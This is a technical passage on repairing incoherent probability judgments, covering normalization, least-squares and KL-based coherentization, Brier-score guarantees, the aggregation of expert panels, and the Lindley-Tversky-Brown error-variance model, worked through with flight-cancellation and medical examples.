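If time allows, it is best to collect unrestricted answers first, record their total, and then ask the judge to make them add up to 100%. This gives the analyst both the original answers and the judge's own corrections. Using a second list of cases with some of the judges would show how much the result depends on which cases are listed.

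### Why normalization fails on a premise chain

None of these repairs works on a premise chain as it stands. The steps of the project described earlier (permit, funding, finishing on time) had probabilities of 80%, 50% and 50%. These add up to 180%, which is coherent. Normalization would change them to 44%, 28% and 28%, and reduce the probability that all three happen from 20% to about 3%.

Normalization requires a partition, and these premises don't form one, because the chain describes a future in which all of them are true. Their probabilities also depend on different conditions. The funding figure assumes the permit comes through, and the figure for finishing on time assumes both the permit and the funding. Each premise does form a partition with its own complement under the same condition. If the judge gives funding 50% and no funding 60%, both assuming a permit, the analyst can normalize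 that pair to 45% and 55% and leave the other steps unchanged.

The chain can still conflict with a direct estimate. If the judge gives the whole project a 30% chance of success, the analyst could multiply the probability of each step by about 1.145, which raises the product from 20% to 30%. But the rules of probability don't justify changing every step by the same factor, and a step at 90% would rise to 103%. To normalize across the whole chain, the analyst would first have to divide it into mutually exclusive outcomes, such as "no permit" and "a permit but no funding", and ask for the probability of each.

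## Computing the nearest consistent probabilities

Normalization works only on a partition, and the judge's five answers about the flight don't form one, because the 20% for cancellation covers the same cases as its three parts. Coherentization handles any collection of events by replacing all the answers at once with the nearest coherent set, under a stated measure of distance. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed the best-known version in 2006 and called it the coherent approximation principle. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, describe it as choosing the coherent probabilities with the smallest total squared difference from the judgments.

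### Possible worlds and squared distance

The calculation starts with a list of possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how the events in the questionnaire could turn out. The flight has four:

| Possible world | Cancellation | Weather | Technical fault | Other reason | No cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled for weather | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancelled for a fault | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
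| Cancelled for another reason | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Departs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The analyst gives each of the four worlds an unknown probability. These probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to one. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds with a 1 in its column, so the probability of cancellation is the sum for the first three worlds. A set of answers is coherent if some choice of world probabilities produces all of them. The analyst then looks for the world probabilities that minimize the sum of the squared changes to the judge's answers.

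With only the whole and its three parts, finding the nearest consistent probabilities takes no algebra. The four changes have to close a gap of 10 points, and squaring gives more weight to one large change than to several small ones with the same total. The squared changes add up to 100 if the whole rises by 10 points, about 33 if each part falls by 3.33, and 25, the minimum, if the whole rises by 2.5 and each part falls by 2.5. Cancellation becomes 22.5%, and the parts become 9.5%, 7.5% and 5.5%.

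Now add the judge's 80% for no cancellation. If the whole rises by u points, the complement has to fall by u, and each part has to fall by (10 − u)/3. The total cost is

2u² + (10 − u)²/3

This is smallest when u is 10/7, or about 1.4. The probability of cancellation becomes 21.4%, the probability of no cancellation becomes 78.6%, and the three parts become 9.1%, 7.1% and 5.1%. Before rounding, the parts add up exactly to the probability of cancellation.

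The extra question has lowered the repaired probability of cancellation by more than a point, although the judge may have answered it by simply subtracting 20 from 100. In this example, the repaired figure is a weighted average of 20% and 30%. The weight on 20% is the number of answers that support it, and the weight on 30% is one divided by the number of parts. The weights are 1 and 1/3 when only the judgment of the whole supports 20%, and 2 and 1/3 when the complement supports it too. Splitting the same 30% among six reasons instead of three would also reduce the influence of the parts.

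Predd and colleagues point out that least squares finds the most likely coherent set of probabilities if each answer is a coherent probability plus independent random noise of the same size. Under that assumption, a sum of three answers has three times the variance of one, so it should get a third of the weight. But when a judge gives the probability of an event and then works out its complement by subtraction, the errors in the two answers aren't independent. The analyst should leave such a complement out of the calculation or reduce its weight.

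### Why the total Brier score must fall

A least-squares repair lowers the total Brier score however the events turn out. The proof needs only some geometry, with each set of answers treated as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities.

1. Each row of the table above is a possible outcome, written as zeros and ones. It is also a coherent set of probabilities, since it is what someone certain of that world would give.
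2. Every coherent set is a weighted average of these rows, with the world probabilities as weights. Any point on the straight line between two coherent sets is therefore coherent too. Mathematicians call a set with this property convex.
3. Let J be the judge's answers, N the nearest coherent set and O the outcome. Every point on the line from N to O is coherent. If the angle at N between J and O were less than 90 degrees, a short step from N towards O would lead to a coherent point closer to J. That is impossible, because N is the closest. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees.
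4. In a triangle with an angle of 90 degrees or more, the square of the side opposite that angle is at least the sum of the other two squares:

(distance from J to O)² ≥ (distance from J to N)² + (distance from N to O)²

The left-hand side is the total Brier score of the judge's answers, and the last term is the total after the repair. The total therefore falls by at least the squared distance between the original and repaired answers. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) credit Bruno de Finetti with the description of the coherent set used in the second step. They also prove the converse, that no other set of numbers scores better than a coherent set in every outcome.

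The first repair moved four answers by 0.025 each, so the guaranteed improvement is 4 × 0.025², or 0.0025:

| What happens | Total before | Total after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled for weather | 1.4308 | 1.4283 | 0.0025 |
| Cancelled for a fault | 1.4708 | 1.4683 | 0.0025 |
| Cancelled for another reason | 1.5108 | 1.5083 | 0.0025 |
| Departs | 0.0708 | 0.0683 | 0.0025 |

The improvement is certain but small. It grows with the square of the gap, so a judge whose probabilities for the parts add up to 20 points more than the probability for the whole could gain four times as much as a judge with a 10-point gap.

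The guarantee also covers only the total score. If the flight departs, the score for cancellation gets worse, from 0.0400 to 0.0506, because the repair raised its probability from 20% to 22.5%. The scores for the parts together improve by slightly more. If the airline cancels the flight because of the weather, the score for cancellation improves and the score for weather gets worse. An analyst who wants only the probability of cancellation has no guarantee, and should expect the repair to worsen the score if the true probability is below 21.25%.

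Other coherent repairs may not even guarantee a lower total squared error. If the analyst keeps the 20% for cancellation and scales the parts down to match, the total for the four answers rises from 1.4308 to 1.4937 when the flight is cancelled for weather. If the analyst instead trusts the parts and raises cancellation to 30%, the total rises from 0.0708 to 0.1208 when the flight departs. The least-squares repair is a safe choice for an analyst who knows only the numbers, but one who knows which answers are wrong, for example because the judge forgot about a strike, may do better with one of the other repairs.

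### Too many worlds

The flight has only four worlds because the three reasons exclude one another. Events with no logical connection can occur in any combination, so n of them have 2ⁿ worlds. Ten such events have 1,024 worlds, and thirty have more than a billion. One data set that Predd and colleagues used had thirty basic events. In it, 47 business students at Rice University judged the prospects of ten stocks, including combinations of events, such as one happening without another. Together the students assessed 1,598 different events.

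Coherentization is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time as the number of events grows. A cleverer way of listing the worlds would not change this. Suppose a judge gives 100% to each of a long list of complicated statements. These answers are coherent only if all the statements can be true together. Coherentization has to check whether they can, and that check is itself NP-hard.

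Predd and colleagues avoid the full list of worlds by repairing a few answers at a time:

1. Divide the answers into small overlapping groups, each linked by a rule of probability. One group might contain an event and its complement, and another might contain two events and their combination.
2. Find the least-squares repair for one group, and leave all the other answers alone.
3. Move to the next group, starting from the numbers as they now stand.
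4. Go through all the groups repeatedly, until the numbers stop changing.

The method is called alternating projection, because finding the nearest point in a set is known as projecting onto it. For the flight, one group can contain the whole and its three parts, and the other the whole and its complement:

| Step | Cancellation | No cancellation | Weather | Technical fault | Other reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
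| Judge's answers | 20 | 80 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Repair whole and parts | 22.5 | 80 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Repair whole and complement | 21.25 | 78.75 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Repair whole and parts | 21.56 | 78.75 | 9.19 | 7.19 | 5.19 |
| Repair whole and complement | 21.41 | 78.59 | 9.19 | 7.19 | 5.19 |
| Limit | 21.43 | 78.57 | 9.14 | 7.14 | 5.14 |

The algorithm converges to the same repair as the direct calculation. On a 1 GHz processor, it took about ten seconds to combine the stock forecasts, while the method Osherson and Vardi had used took hours. On all five data sets Predd and colleagues tried, it settled within ten passes through the answers.

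Working on small groups makes the algorithm faster, but the whole set may still be incoherent even when each group is coherent. Suppose a judge gives 50% to each of three events and 0% to every pair of them happening together. Any two of the events pass, because the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events can add up to 100%. But the three probabilities total 150%, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events. An algorithm that checked only pairs and their combinations would leave these answers unchanged. Using larger groups would catch the error but slow the calculation.

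The limit may also differ from the nearest point. Predd and colleagues guarantee the nearest point only when every rule is an equation, as both are in the flight example. Many rules are inequalities, such as the rule that a part cannot exceed its whole, and with these the algorithm may stop at a locally coherent set that is slightly farther away than necessary. (A related method, Dykstra's algorithm, corrects for this by keeping track of earlier adjustments.)

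The Brier guarantee still holds, in a weaker form, under both compromises. Every possible outcome satisfies the rules in every group, so no step of the algorithm can raise the total score. The loss of precision seems minor in practice. When Predd and colleagues repaired each student's stock forecasts separately, the average Brier score was 0.273, compared with 0.272 for an exact calculation.

### Choosing a distance

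Squared distance treats a change of ten percentage points as equally serious anywhere on the scale. Jones (2011) objects to this in *Coherent Approximation of Distributed Expert Assessments*, using the example of three exclusive and exhaustive events to which experts have assigned probabilities of 20%, 70% and 70%. The least-squares repair is 0%, 50% and 50%. An expert who gives an event a 20% probability would accept either side of a bet at odds of four to one. At the repaired probability of 0%, the same expert would refuse to bet on the event however much it paid.

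Jones considers the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence as an alternative. For a single event with a judged probability q and a repaired probability p, the binary version is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The analyst adds this measure up over all the events. It becomes very steep as p approaches 0 or 1, so minimizing the total doesn't turn an uncertain answer into a certain one. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, show that on a partition, minimizing the total changes the log odds of every answer by the same amount, which multiplies all the odds by one factor. This recovers relative support when packing has distorted every answer's odds equally.

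Another version counts only the answers themselves and ignores their complements. For each event it adds up p ln(p/q) − p + q, and on a partition it leads to ordinary normalization. The Tel Aviv physicians' average judgments of the heart attack patient, which totalled 164%, show how much the choice can matter:

| Prognosis | Average judgment | Squared distance | Binary KL | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
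| Dies during this admission | 14% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.5% |
| Survives admission, dies within a year | 26% | 9.3% | 12.6% | 15.9% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% | 38.3% | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| Survives more than ten years | 69% | 52.3% | 47.7% | 42.1% |

Since the first answer can't go below zero, the nearest coherent set puts it at zero and subtracts 16.7 points from each of the others. No physician would accept a 0% chance that a man with a heart attack will die in hospital, but the Brier guarantee holds even if the man dies. The score for that answer then rises from 0.74 to 1, but the total falls from 1.59 to 1.43 because the other three answers were much too high.

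This repair would score differently under another scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −ln q if an event judged to have probability q happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so giving 0% to something that happens results in an infinite penalty. The proof by Predd, Osherson and colleagues covers this and every other proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if judges minimize their expected penalty only by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper, so someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a lower penalty for answering 60% (0.24) than for answering 65% (0.2425). The absolute difference between the probability and the outcome is not proper, because the same person could reduce the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47 by answering 65%.

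Each proper rule has its own distance, and the repair that minimizes this distance lowers the total penalty under that rule in every outcome. The choice of distance therefore determines which errors count as serious. The distance is squared distance for the Brier score and binary KL for the logarithmic rule. Normalization also lowers the total penalty in every outcome, but under a less familiar rule, where the penalty for a stated probability q is q, plus −ln q if the event happens. For the flight's three reasons and its complement, normalization lowers this penalty by 0.0047 whichever case occurs, but raises the total Brier score from 0.071 to 0.100 if the flight departs.

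For probabilities in the middle of the scale, the choice between squared distance and binary KL makes little difference. On the judge's five answers, binary KL puts the probability of cancellation at 22.6%, against 21.4% for squared distance. Binary KL is also sensitive to the extra question, and gives 24.1% without the complement. The difference between the two methods is larger for rare events. For the two answers about the airline's bankruptcy, 0.1% and 1%, squared distance gives the mean, 0.55%, while binary KL averages the log odds, which gives 0.32%. Squared distance seems reasonable for flights and elections, but for events as rare as this one the KL repair is easier to defend because it takes account of ratios.

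KL divergence changes when the judged and repaired probabilities swap places in the formula. Hess and Levine show that the swapped version finds the most likely coherent set if each judge has observed independent trials and reports how often the event occurred. This is a good reason to use it with such data, but Pettigrew points out that the guarantee of greater accuracy applies only to the original order.

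Researchers also use these distances to look for beliefs inside language models. Hess and Levine discuss a method by Burns and colleagues that trains a probe, a simple formula that computes a probability from a model's internal state. The training uses pairs of statements and their negations, and penalizes the squared difference between the sum of each pair's probabilities and 100%. This penalty is twice the squared distance to the nearest coherent pair. A second penalty discourages the probe from assigning 50% to every statement. Hess and Levine propose measuring the distance for larger sets of related statements, which would make the probe's outputs satisfy more of the rules of probability.

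### Combining several judges

The same calculation can combine a panel's answers, even if the experts are incoherent or skip some of the questions. Predd and colleagues illustrate the problem with three judges who assess two events and their combination, with one answer missing from each:

| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | Least-squares repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 75% | 60% | – | 67.5% | 67.5% |
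| Second event | 20% | – | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Both events | – | 40% | 0% | 20% | 15% |

Each judge is coherent, but the averages are not, because they make both events together more probable than the second event alone. The nearest coherent set puts both of these probabilities at 15%. If all the judges are coherent and answer every question, the method reduces to ordinary averaging. *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* presents it as a generalization of averaging that lets experts choose which events to assess. On a panel, the Brier guarantee applies to all the judges' answers together, so the judges improve on average, but a particular judge may not.

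The analyst could also repair each judge separately and then average the results. Pettigrew asks when the order makes no difference. Pettigrew's epidemiologist who gave a flu pandemic 50% and no pandemic 10% has a colleague who gives them 20% and 60%. With equal weights, there are two common ways to average their answers. The arithmetic mean adds the two probabilities and halves the sum. The geometric mean takes the square root of their product, followed by normalization. The probability of a pandemic comes out as follows:

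| Repair | Average | Repair, then average | Average, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | Arithmetic | 50% | 50% |
| Normalization | Arithmetic | 54.2% | 50% |
| Normalization | Geometric | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Squared distance | Geometric | 50% | 56.4% |

For an event and its complement, Pettigrew proves that the order of reconciling and averaging never affects the result when squared distance is paired with arithmetic averaging, or normalization with geometric averaging. With the other two pairings, the order can change the result. An analyst who uses one of them therefore has to defend the order as well as the methods, and there may be no good reason to prefer either order.

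On longer lists, the order of repairing and averaging still doesn't matter for normalization with geometric averaging, but it can matter for squared distance with ordinary averaging when a repair sets an answer to zero. Suppose one judge gives three exclusive and exhaustive cases 90%, 90% and 10%, and a second gives them 20%, 20% and 60%. Minimizing squared distance changes the first judge's answers to 50%, 50% and 0%, and averaging these with the second judge's gives 35%, 35% and 30%. Averaging first and then repairing gives 40%, 40% and 20%. The two orders give the same result if adding the same amount to every answer, or subtracting it, never pushes one below zero.

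When a questionnaire asks about a whole as well as its parts, the extra question can change the result of geometric averaging, even when the experts are coherent. In another of Pettigrew's examples, two coherent experts give probabilities for a pandemic in 2019, in 2020 and in neither year. One gives 20%, 30% and 50%, and the other gives 60%, 30% and 10%. They also give 50% and 90% for a pandemic in either of the two years. Arithmetic averaging gives 70% for this last question, whether the analyst averages the answers directly or adds up the averages for the separate years. The geometric average of the three separate cases gives 74.3%, but the coherent set with the smallest average KL divergence from all four of each expert's answers gives 72.8%. This difference favours squared distance and arithmetic averaging for questionnaires that mix wholes and parts.

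### Conditional probabilities

The proof so far covers only the probabilities of plain events. It fails at its second step for conditional probabilities such as "cancellation given a storm", because the product rule multiplies two unknown numbers and the sets of answers that satisfy it are not convex. For example, the earlier two judges, one confident and one sceptical about two linked claims, were each coherent. But the average of their answers is 50% for the first claim, 50% for the second given the first, and 41% for both together, where the product rule requires 25%.

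Without convexity, the nearest coherent set can be less accurate than the original answers. Suppose a judge gives a storm 45%, cancellation given a storm 45%, and a storm with a cancellation 35%. The first two answers imply only about 20% for the third. The nearest coherent set by squared distance is 50%, 50% and 25%. To score these answers, count the conditional one only if there is a storm, since otherwise it can't be right or wrong:

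| What happens | Judge's answers | Nearest by squared distance | Nearest with the adjusted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm and cancellation | 1.0275 | 1.0625 | 1.0147 |
| Storm, no cancellation | 0.6275 | 0.5625 | 0.6147 |
| No storm | 0.3250 | 0.3125 | 0.3122 |

If a storm leads to a cancellation, the ordinary repair makes the total worse. Squared distance counts the full squared change in the conditional answer, even though that answer is scored only if there is a storm. The adjusted distance in the last column instead multiplies that squared change by the repaired probability of a storm. The repaired answers are then 49.2%, 53.6% and 26.4%, and the total falls by about 0.013 in all three cases. The adjustment works because this distance is convex when written in terms of the probabilities of the possible worlds, even though the sets of answers are not convex.

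Squared distance has another drawback for premise chains, which consist mostly of conditional probabilities. For the project with steps of 80%, 50% and 50% and a direct estimate of 30%, the ordinary least-squares repair raises the steps to 82%, 53% and 53% and lowers the direct estimate to 23%. This may be acceptable, but the direct estimate falls by seven points while no step rises by more than about three.

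The repair becomes lopsided when probabilities are smaller. Suppose a judge gives each of three steps 10%, which implies 0.1% for the whole chain, but directly estimates the chain at 1%. The least-squares repair leaves each step at about 10% and cuts the direct estimate to 0.1%, a tenth of its original value. It does this only because 0.9 percentage points is a small distance, not because the step estimates are more trustworthy. A repair on a logarithmic scale would divide the tenfold disagreement more evenly.

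## Giving more weight to the more reliable judgments

An ordinary least-squares repair treats all of a judge's answers as equally reliable, but an analyst often has reason to trust some more than others. The judge may have taken the 20% for cancellation from years of records and guessed at the technical faults, or may have thought hard about each cause and picked the 20% in a second. If the analyst can estimate the likely error in each answer, the repair can change the less reliable answers a lot and the more reliable ones very little.

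Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978; journal version 1979), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, developed a statistical model for giving more weight to the more reliable judgments. They compare the analyst to a surveyor, whose measured angles and distances never quite fit the rules of geometry because each contains some error. The surveyor uses those rules to find the positions that best explain all the measurements together, and an analyst can use the rules of probability in the same way.

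### The judge's opinion and the event itself

The model consists of an event, the judge's underlying coherent probability π for it, and the probability q that the judge states. π and q may differ because people find it hard to put an exact number on an opinion. The analyst, who may be another person or the judge in a more reflective mood, sees only q.

In the internal approach, the analyst tries to recover π. By Bayes' theorem,

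P(π given q) ∝ P(q given π) × P(π)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In the external approach, the analyst wants the probability of the event A and treats the judge's answer as evidence about it, much as a doctor treats a test result:

P(A given q) ∝ P(q given A) × P(A)

The two approaches can lead to very different probabilities. Lindley and colleagues mention a weather forecaster who always says 60% before a rainy day and 40% before a dry one. The internal approach leaves the 60% unchanged because it is the forecaster's actual opinion. But an outside analyst who knows the forecaster's record can be certain of rain on hearing "60%".

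In a less extreme example, a judge gives an event 60% and its complement 30%. The internal approach averages the two answers' log odds and puts the judge's opinion at 65%. For the external approach, suppose the analyst starts at 50% and expects the judge's opinion to average about 73% for events that happen and 27% for those that don't. The judge's answers are more typical of an event that happens, so the analyst ends at about 77%, which is higher than both the 60% the judge gave the event and the 70% implied by the answer for its complement.

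In the internal approach, the analyst assumes that a coherent opinion lies behind the stated numbers. The analyst must also know how large the errors are and whether they tend to go in one direction, but needs no opinion about flights. In the external approach, the analyst needs their own starting probability for the event and must know what the judge tends to say when the event is going to happen and when it isn't. If there are several linked answers, the analyst must know how they tend to vary together. Lindley and colleagues find the internal approach simpler, but consider the external one essential for a decision maker who must combine the opinions of several experts.

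### Dividing the gap

In the simplest internal model, each answer is the judge's underlying probability plus an error:

q_i = π_i + e_i

The errors are independent and normally distributed. Each has a mean of zero and its own variance σ_i², the average squared size of the error. If the analyst has no strong prior view of the judge's opinion, the best estimate is the coherent set that minimizes

(q_1 − π_1)²/σ_1² + (q_2 − π_2)²/σ_2² + …

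For a whole and its parts, the solution is simple. The answers divide the gap in proportion to their error variances.

Suppose the judge's packed answer, the 20% for cancellation, has four times the error variance of each part. The variances are then 4, 1, 1 and 1, which total 7. The whole takes four-sevenths of the 10-point gap and rises by 5.7 points, to 25.7%. Each part falls by one-seventh of the gap, or 1.4 points, which leaves 10.6%, 8.6% and 6.6%. (The 80% for the complement is left out here, on the assumption that the judge got it by subtraction.)

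The same calculation with other variances shows how much depends on them:

| Error variance of the whole, compared with each part | Cancellation | Weather | Technical fault | Other reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8.7% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| A quarter | 20.8% | 8.9% | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| The same | 22.5% | 9.5% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Three times | 25% | 10.3% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| Four times | 25.7% | 10.6% | 8.6% | 6.6% |

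An analyst who uses equal weights assumes that the judge's error on a 20% event is typically as large, in percentage points, as the error on an 8% event. Taking the midpoint of 20% and 30% to avoid the issue still means assuming that the whole has three times the variance of each part. An analyst who keeps the 20% and reduces the parts to match it assumes that the whole contains no error.

The model also shows how much the extra questions help. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points for each part and 6 for the whole, the error in the sum of the parts has a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Combining that sum with the direct judgment of the probability of cancellation reduces the standard deviation to 3.9 points.

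### Errors that go together

That gain depends on the errors being independent. A judge who has just read about a plane crash may overstate every cause of cancellation, so the errors offset each other less when the parts are added up. If the errors in each pair of parts have a correlation of 0.5, the repaired probability of cancellation falls from 25.7% to 24%.

Lindley and colleagues give an example in which correlation between errors affects the precision of the reconciled estimate more than the estimate itself. Someone puts the probability of a major American energy crisis in the next decade at 70%. They also put it at 50% if effective new solar technology arrives and 80% if it doesn't, and give the technology a 50% chance of arriving. The last three judgments imply a 65% chance of a crisis. If the errors are independent and of equal size, the reconciled figure is 67%, and its precision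 (one divided by the variance) is three times that of the direct estimate. If the errors have correlations of 0.5, the figure is still 67%, but its precision is only one and a half times that of the direct estimate.

The reconciled figure was also 67% when they assumed errors of constant size in log odds, so they describe the procedure as fairly robust. But the direct and implied figures were only five points apart, so the result could not have changed much.

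Assuming normal errors makes very large mistakes almost impossible, so one wild answer can pull the result a long way. *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* discusses a related problem, in which several people each give a mean and a standard deviation for the same quantity, and illustrates the advantages of t-distributions. These allow for occasional large errors, so an answer far from the others can have less influence.

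### Errors in a chain

The model can also reconcile a premise chain with a direct estimate. In another example from Lindley and colleagues, someone gives a 40% chance of getting cancer at some point, a 70% chance of dying from it in that case, and a 35% chance of dying from cancer. The first two answers imply a 28% chance of dying from cancer. A small error in the 40% changes this product by 0.7 times as much, and a small error in the 70% changes it by 0.4 times as much. If each answer has the same error variance, the product's variance is about 0.7² + 0.4², or 0.65, times that of the direct estimate. The product therefore gets somewhat more weight, and the reconciled probability is 31%.

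This explains the lopsided repair of the chain with three steps of 10% and a direct estimate of 1%. An error in one step changes the product by only a hundredth as much, so the product's standard deviation is about 58 times smaller than that of the direct estimate. The repair therefore moves the direct estimate almost all the way to the product. But this assumes that an answer of 1% is typically off by as many percentage points as an answer of 10%, which is hard to believe.

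Lindley and colleagues suggest using log odds for small probabilities. The calculation is easy under a similar assumption, that every answer is typically wrong by the same factor. The tenfold disagreement is then divided equally among the four answers on a logarithmic scale, so each step rises from 10% to 17.8% and the direct estimate falls from 1% to 0.56%.

An analyst who uses log odds still has to enforce coherence. Suppose one set of answers gives three exclusive and exhaustive cases 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. Averaging the log odds for each case separately produces 40%, 40% and 10%, which total 90%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* treats this as a decisive objection to averaging log odds. The objection does not apply to the method of Lindley and colleagues, because they search only among coherent sets.

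### When the errors share a direction

Everything so far assumes that the judge's errors average out to zero. That assumption fails if unpacking inflates every part, and no choice of variances will fix the problem. Suppose the judge's real opinion is 20% and the separate questions have inflated each part by 3.3 points. Equal weights then give 22.5%, and the weights that favour the parts give 25.7%, which is worse. Repeating the questions doesn't help either. After 16 independent rounds, the standard deviation of the repaired figure would be about one point, but the figure would still be close to 25.7%, so the analyst would only be more confident in the wrong answer.

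The model needs a bias term for each kind of question:

stated whole = π − a + error

stated part = π_i + b + error

Here a is the amount by which packing lowers the whole, and b is the amount by which a separate question raises each part. The analyst removes these biases first and then divides what is left of the gap. With the whole at four times the variance of each part, the running example gives:

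| Assumed bias | Cancellation | Weather | Technical fault | Other reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 10.6% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Each part is 2 points too high | 22.3% | 9.4% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| The whole is 6 points too low | 28.3% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Either bias would account for 6 of the 10 points, but the two corrections give results for cancellation that differ by 6 points. The judge's answers can't show which correction is right, because the gap equals a + 3b on average. Even a thousand repetitions would only let us estimate that total, not a and b separately.

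Varying the number of parts could help separate a from b. If the gap averages 10 points with three reasons and 16 with six, and b is the same for both lists, then b is 2 and a is 4. But a longer list may also remind the judge of real possibilities. If it does, the judge's opinion changes between the two lists, and the internal approach has no single π to recover.

### Whether to trust the whole or the parts

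Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, describe an American defence official who had to estimate how many Soviet soldiers were in Eastern Europe in November 1977. The official could update a figure from a thorough study in March 1976, scale up a reliable estimate for one sector of Poland, or start from the size of the whole Soviet army. The methods produced quite different probability distributions, which would have led to quite different decisions.

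Brown and Lindley report that some decision analysts always prefer an answer built from components to a direct one when the two conflict. Others ask only as many questions as their model needs, so that no conflict can appear. Brown and Lindley call this latter habit naive because it prevents the analyst from approaching a problem in several ways. Always preferring the answer built from components is hard to defend as a general rule, since it assumes that the components contain no error worth correcting.

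Favouring the parts still makes sense in some cases. They can bring in a possibility the judge had overlooked, such as the cabin crew's strike vote. Each part can also draw on different knowledge, such as a weather forecast for storms and a maintenance log for faults.

The opposing argument is that people overestimate probabilities when asked about each part of an event separately, as support theory predicts. People also tend to overestimate the probability of unlikely events, and each part is less likely than the whole. There may also be records of how often the whole event happens but not of how often each part does. An airline that cancels one flight in five may not have a usable count of cancellations for each cause.

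The results from the Tel Aviv physicians and from the experts who imagined Canada breaking up support the second argument. But the physicians already knew every possibility on their list, so their study was a weak test of unpacking's main advantage.

It seems reasonable to give the judgment of the whole more weight when it rests on a relevant record, and the judgments of the parts more weight when something has changed since that record began. For an event that has never happened, neither kind of judgment is reliable. The judge has no record to support the estimate for the whole and little experience to keep the estimates for the parts in check, so both biases may be large.

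### Measuring the bias

Outcomes can show which judgments are more reliable when the events happen often. Suppose the judge's direct answers for 400 flights average 20%, the sums of the parts average 30%, and the airline then cancels 22% of the flights. The direct answers were about 2 points too low on average, and the sums were 8 points too high, or about 2.7 points per part. The cancellation rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the data are strong evidence against 30% but can't distinguish 20% from 22%. With only 25 flights, the standard error would be about 8 points, and even 30% could be right. The analyst would need still more flights if a single storm often cancelled many of them.

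This kind of correction moves the analyst from the internal approach towards the external one. It shifts the answers towards what usually happens, which may differ from what the judge believes. This helps with a decision about the flight, but the analyst should not then present the result as the judge's opinion.

The size of the bias probably also depends on the question. A correction learned from three-part questions about flights may be wrong for ten-part questions about wars. A correction of a fixed number of percentage points also can't be right for probabilities close to zero.

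### Where the weights could come from

The most direct way to estimate error variances is to ask the judge for the same probabilities several times. If the answer for cancellation varies between 14% and 26% from week to week while the answer for weather stays between 11% and 13%, the cancellation judgment deserves less weight. But a judge who repeats a remembered answer will look more reliable than one who thinks the question through again.

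A few repetitions also give only a rough estimate of relative reliability. If four answers to each of two questions suggest that one has four times the error variance of the other, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.26 to 62, assuming independent normal errors. Pooling 20 questions of each kind, with four answers to each question, would narrow the interval to between 2.4 and 6.7. An analyst should therefore estimate the reliability of packed and unpacked questions in general and apply the result to a new flight.

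An analyst can use past accuracy to detect bias as well as noise. For each resolved event, the analyst compares the direct answer and the sum of the parts with the outcome, coded 0 or 1. The average error measures the bias. The average squared error also includes the unpredictability of the event itself, but this is the same for both kinds of answer, so the kind with the lower average squared error has been closer to the true probabilities. With a panel of judges, the analyst can also weight each judge, for example by coherence, as Collins, Mandel and colleagues do in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*.

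When no outcomes are available, the analyst can ask the judge which answers feel firmest. Lindley and colleagues tried this with a man who had given probabilities for five possible causes of his own death. The probabilities added up to 83%, and equal weights would have raised each one by 3.4 points. The researchers asked him for a range around each figure, treated its width as proportional to the standard deviation of the error, and gave most of the increase to the figures with the widest ranges.

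Brown and Lindley propose a similar measure, which they call stability. It is how far an answer might shift if the judge thought about it further. Lindley and colleagues illustrate this with a coin and a thumbtack. Most people will keep their 50% for heads however long they think, but different ways of thinking about how a thumbtack lands can lead to very different answers.

Even a simple ranking of the judgments by reliability narrows the result. If the judge is more confident in each part than in the whole, and the analyst accepts this ranking, the whole has a larger error variance than any of the parts. If the parts also have equal variances and the judgments are unbiased, the probability of cancellation must lie between 22.5% and 30%. If the judge is instead more confident in the whole than in each part, it lies between 20% and 22.5% under the same assumptions. But confidence can mislead.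 A judge who vividly remembers last winter's storm may feel sure of the 12% for weather because of the same memory that inflated it.

### Objections to the model

The model's main weakness is that it needs a second layer of judgments. To repair the judge's probabilities, someone has to assess how reliable they are, and those assessments may conflict too. Lindley and colleagues accept that this could lead to an infinite regress, but reply that the analyst has to assume coherence somewhere. They think it reasonable to suppose that a fallible person can detect and reconcile inconsistencies in a calmer moment with pencil and paper.

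Freeling (1981), in *Alternate Theories of Belief and the Implications for Incoherence, Reconciliation, and Sensitivity*, is less satisfied. One could use third-order judgments to repair the second-order ones, but each new layer means less to the person who has to supply it. Freeling sees no indication that this regress converges, although the statistician I. J. Good had argued that it must, since otherwise people would never agree about anything.

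Freeling also doubts that judges have a complete, coherent opinion that an analyst could recover. However many questions a judge answers consistently, the next one may reveal a conflict. On this view, no set of inconsistent answers has a unique reconciliation, and trying to reconcile them is mainly useful for helping judges explore what they believe. This is a serious objection to the internal approach, but an analyst can still use the external one, which needs only a relationship between what the judge says and what happens.

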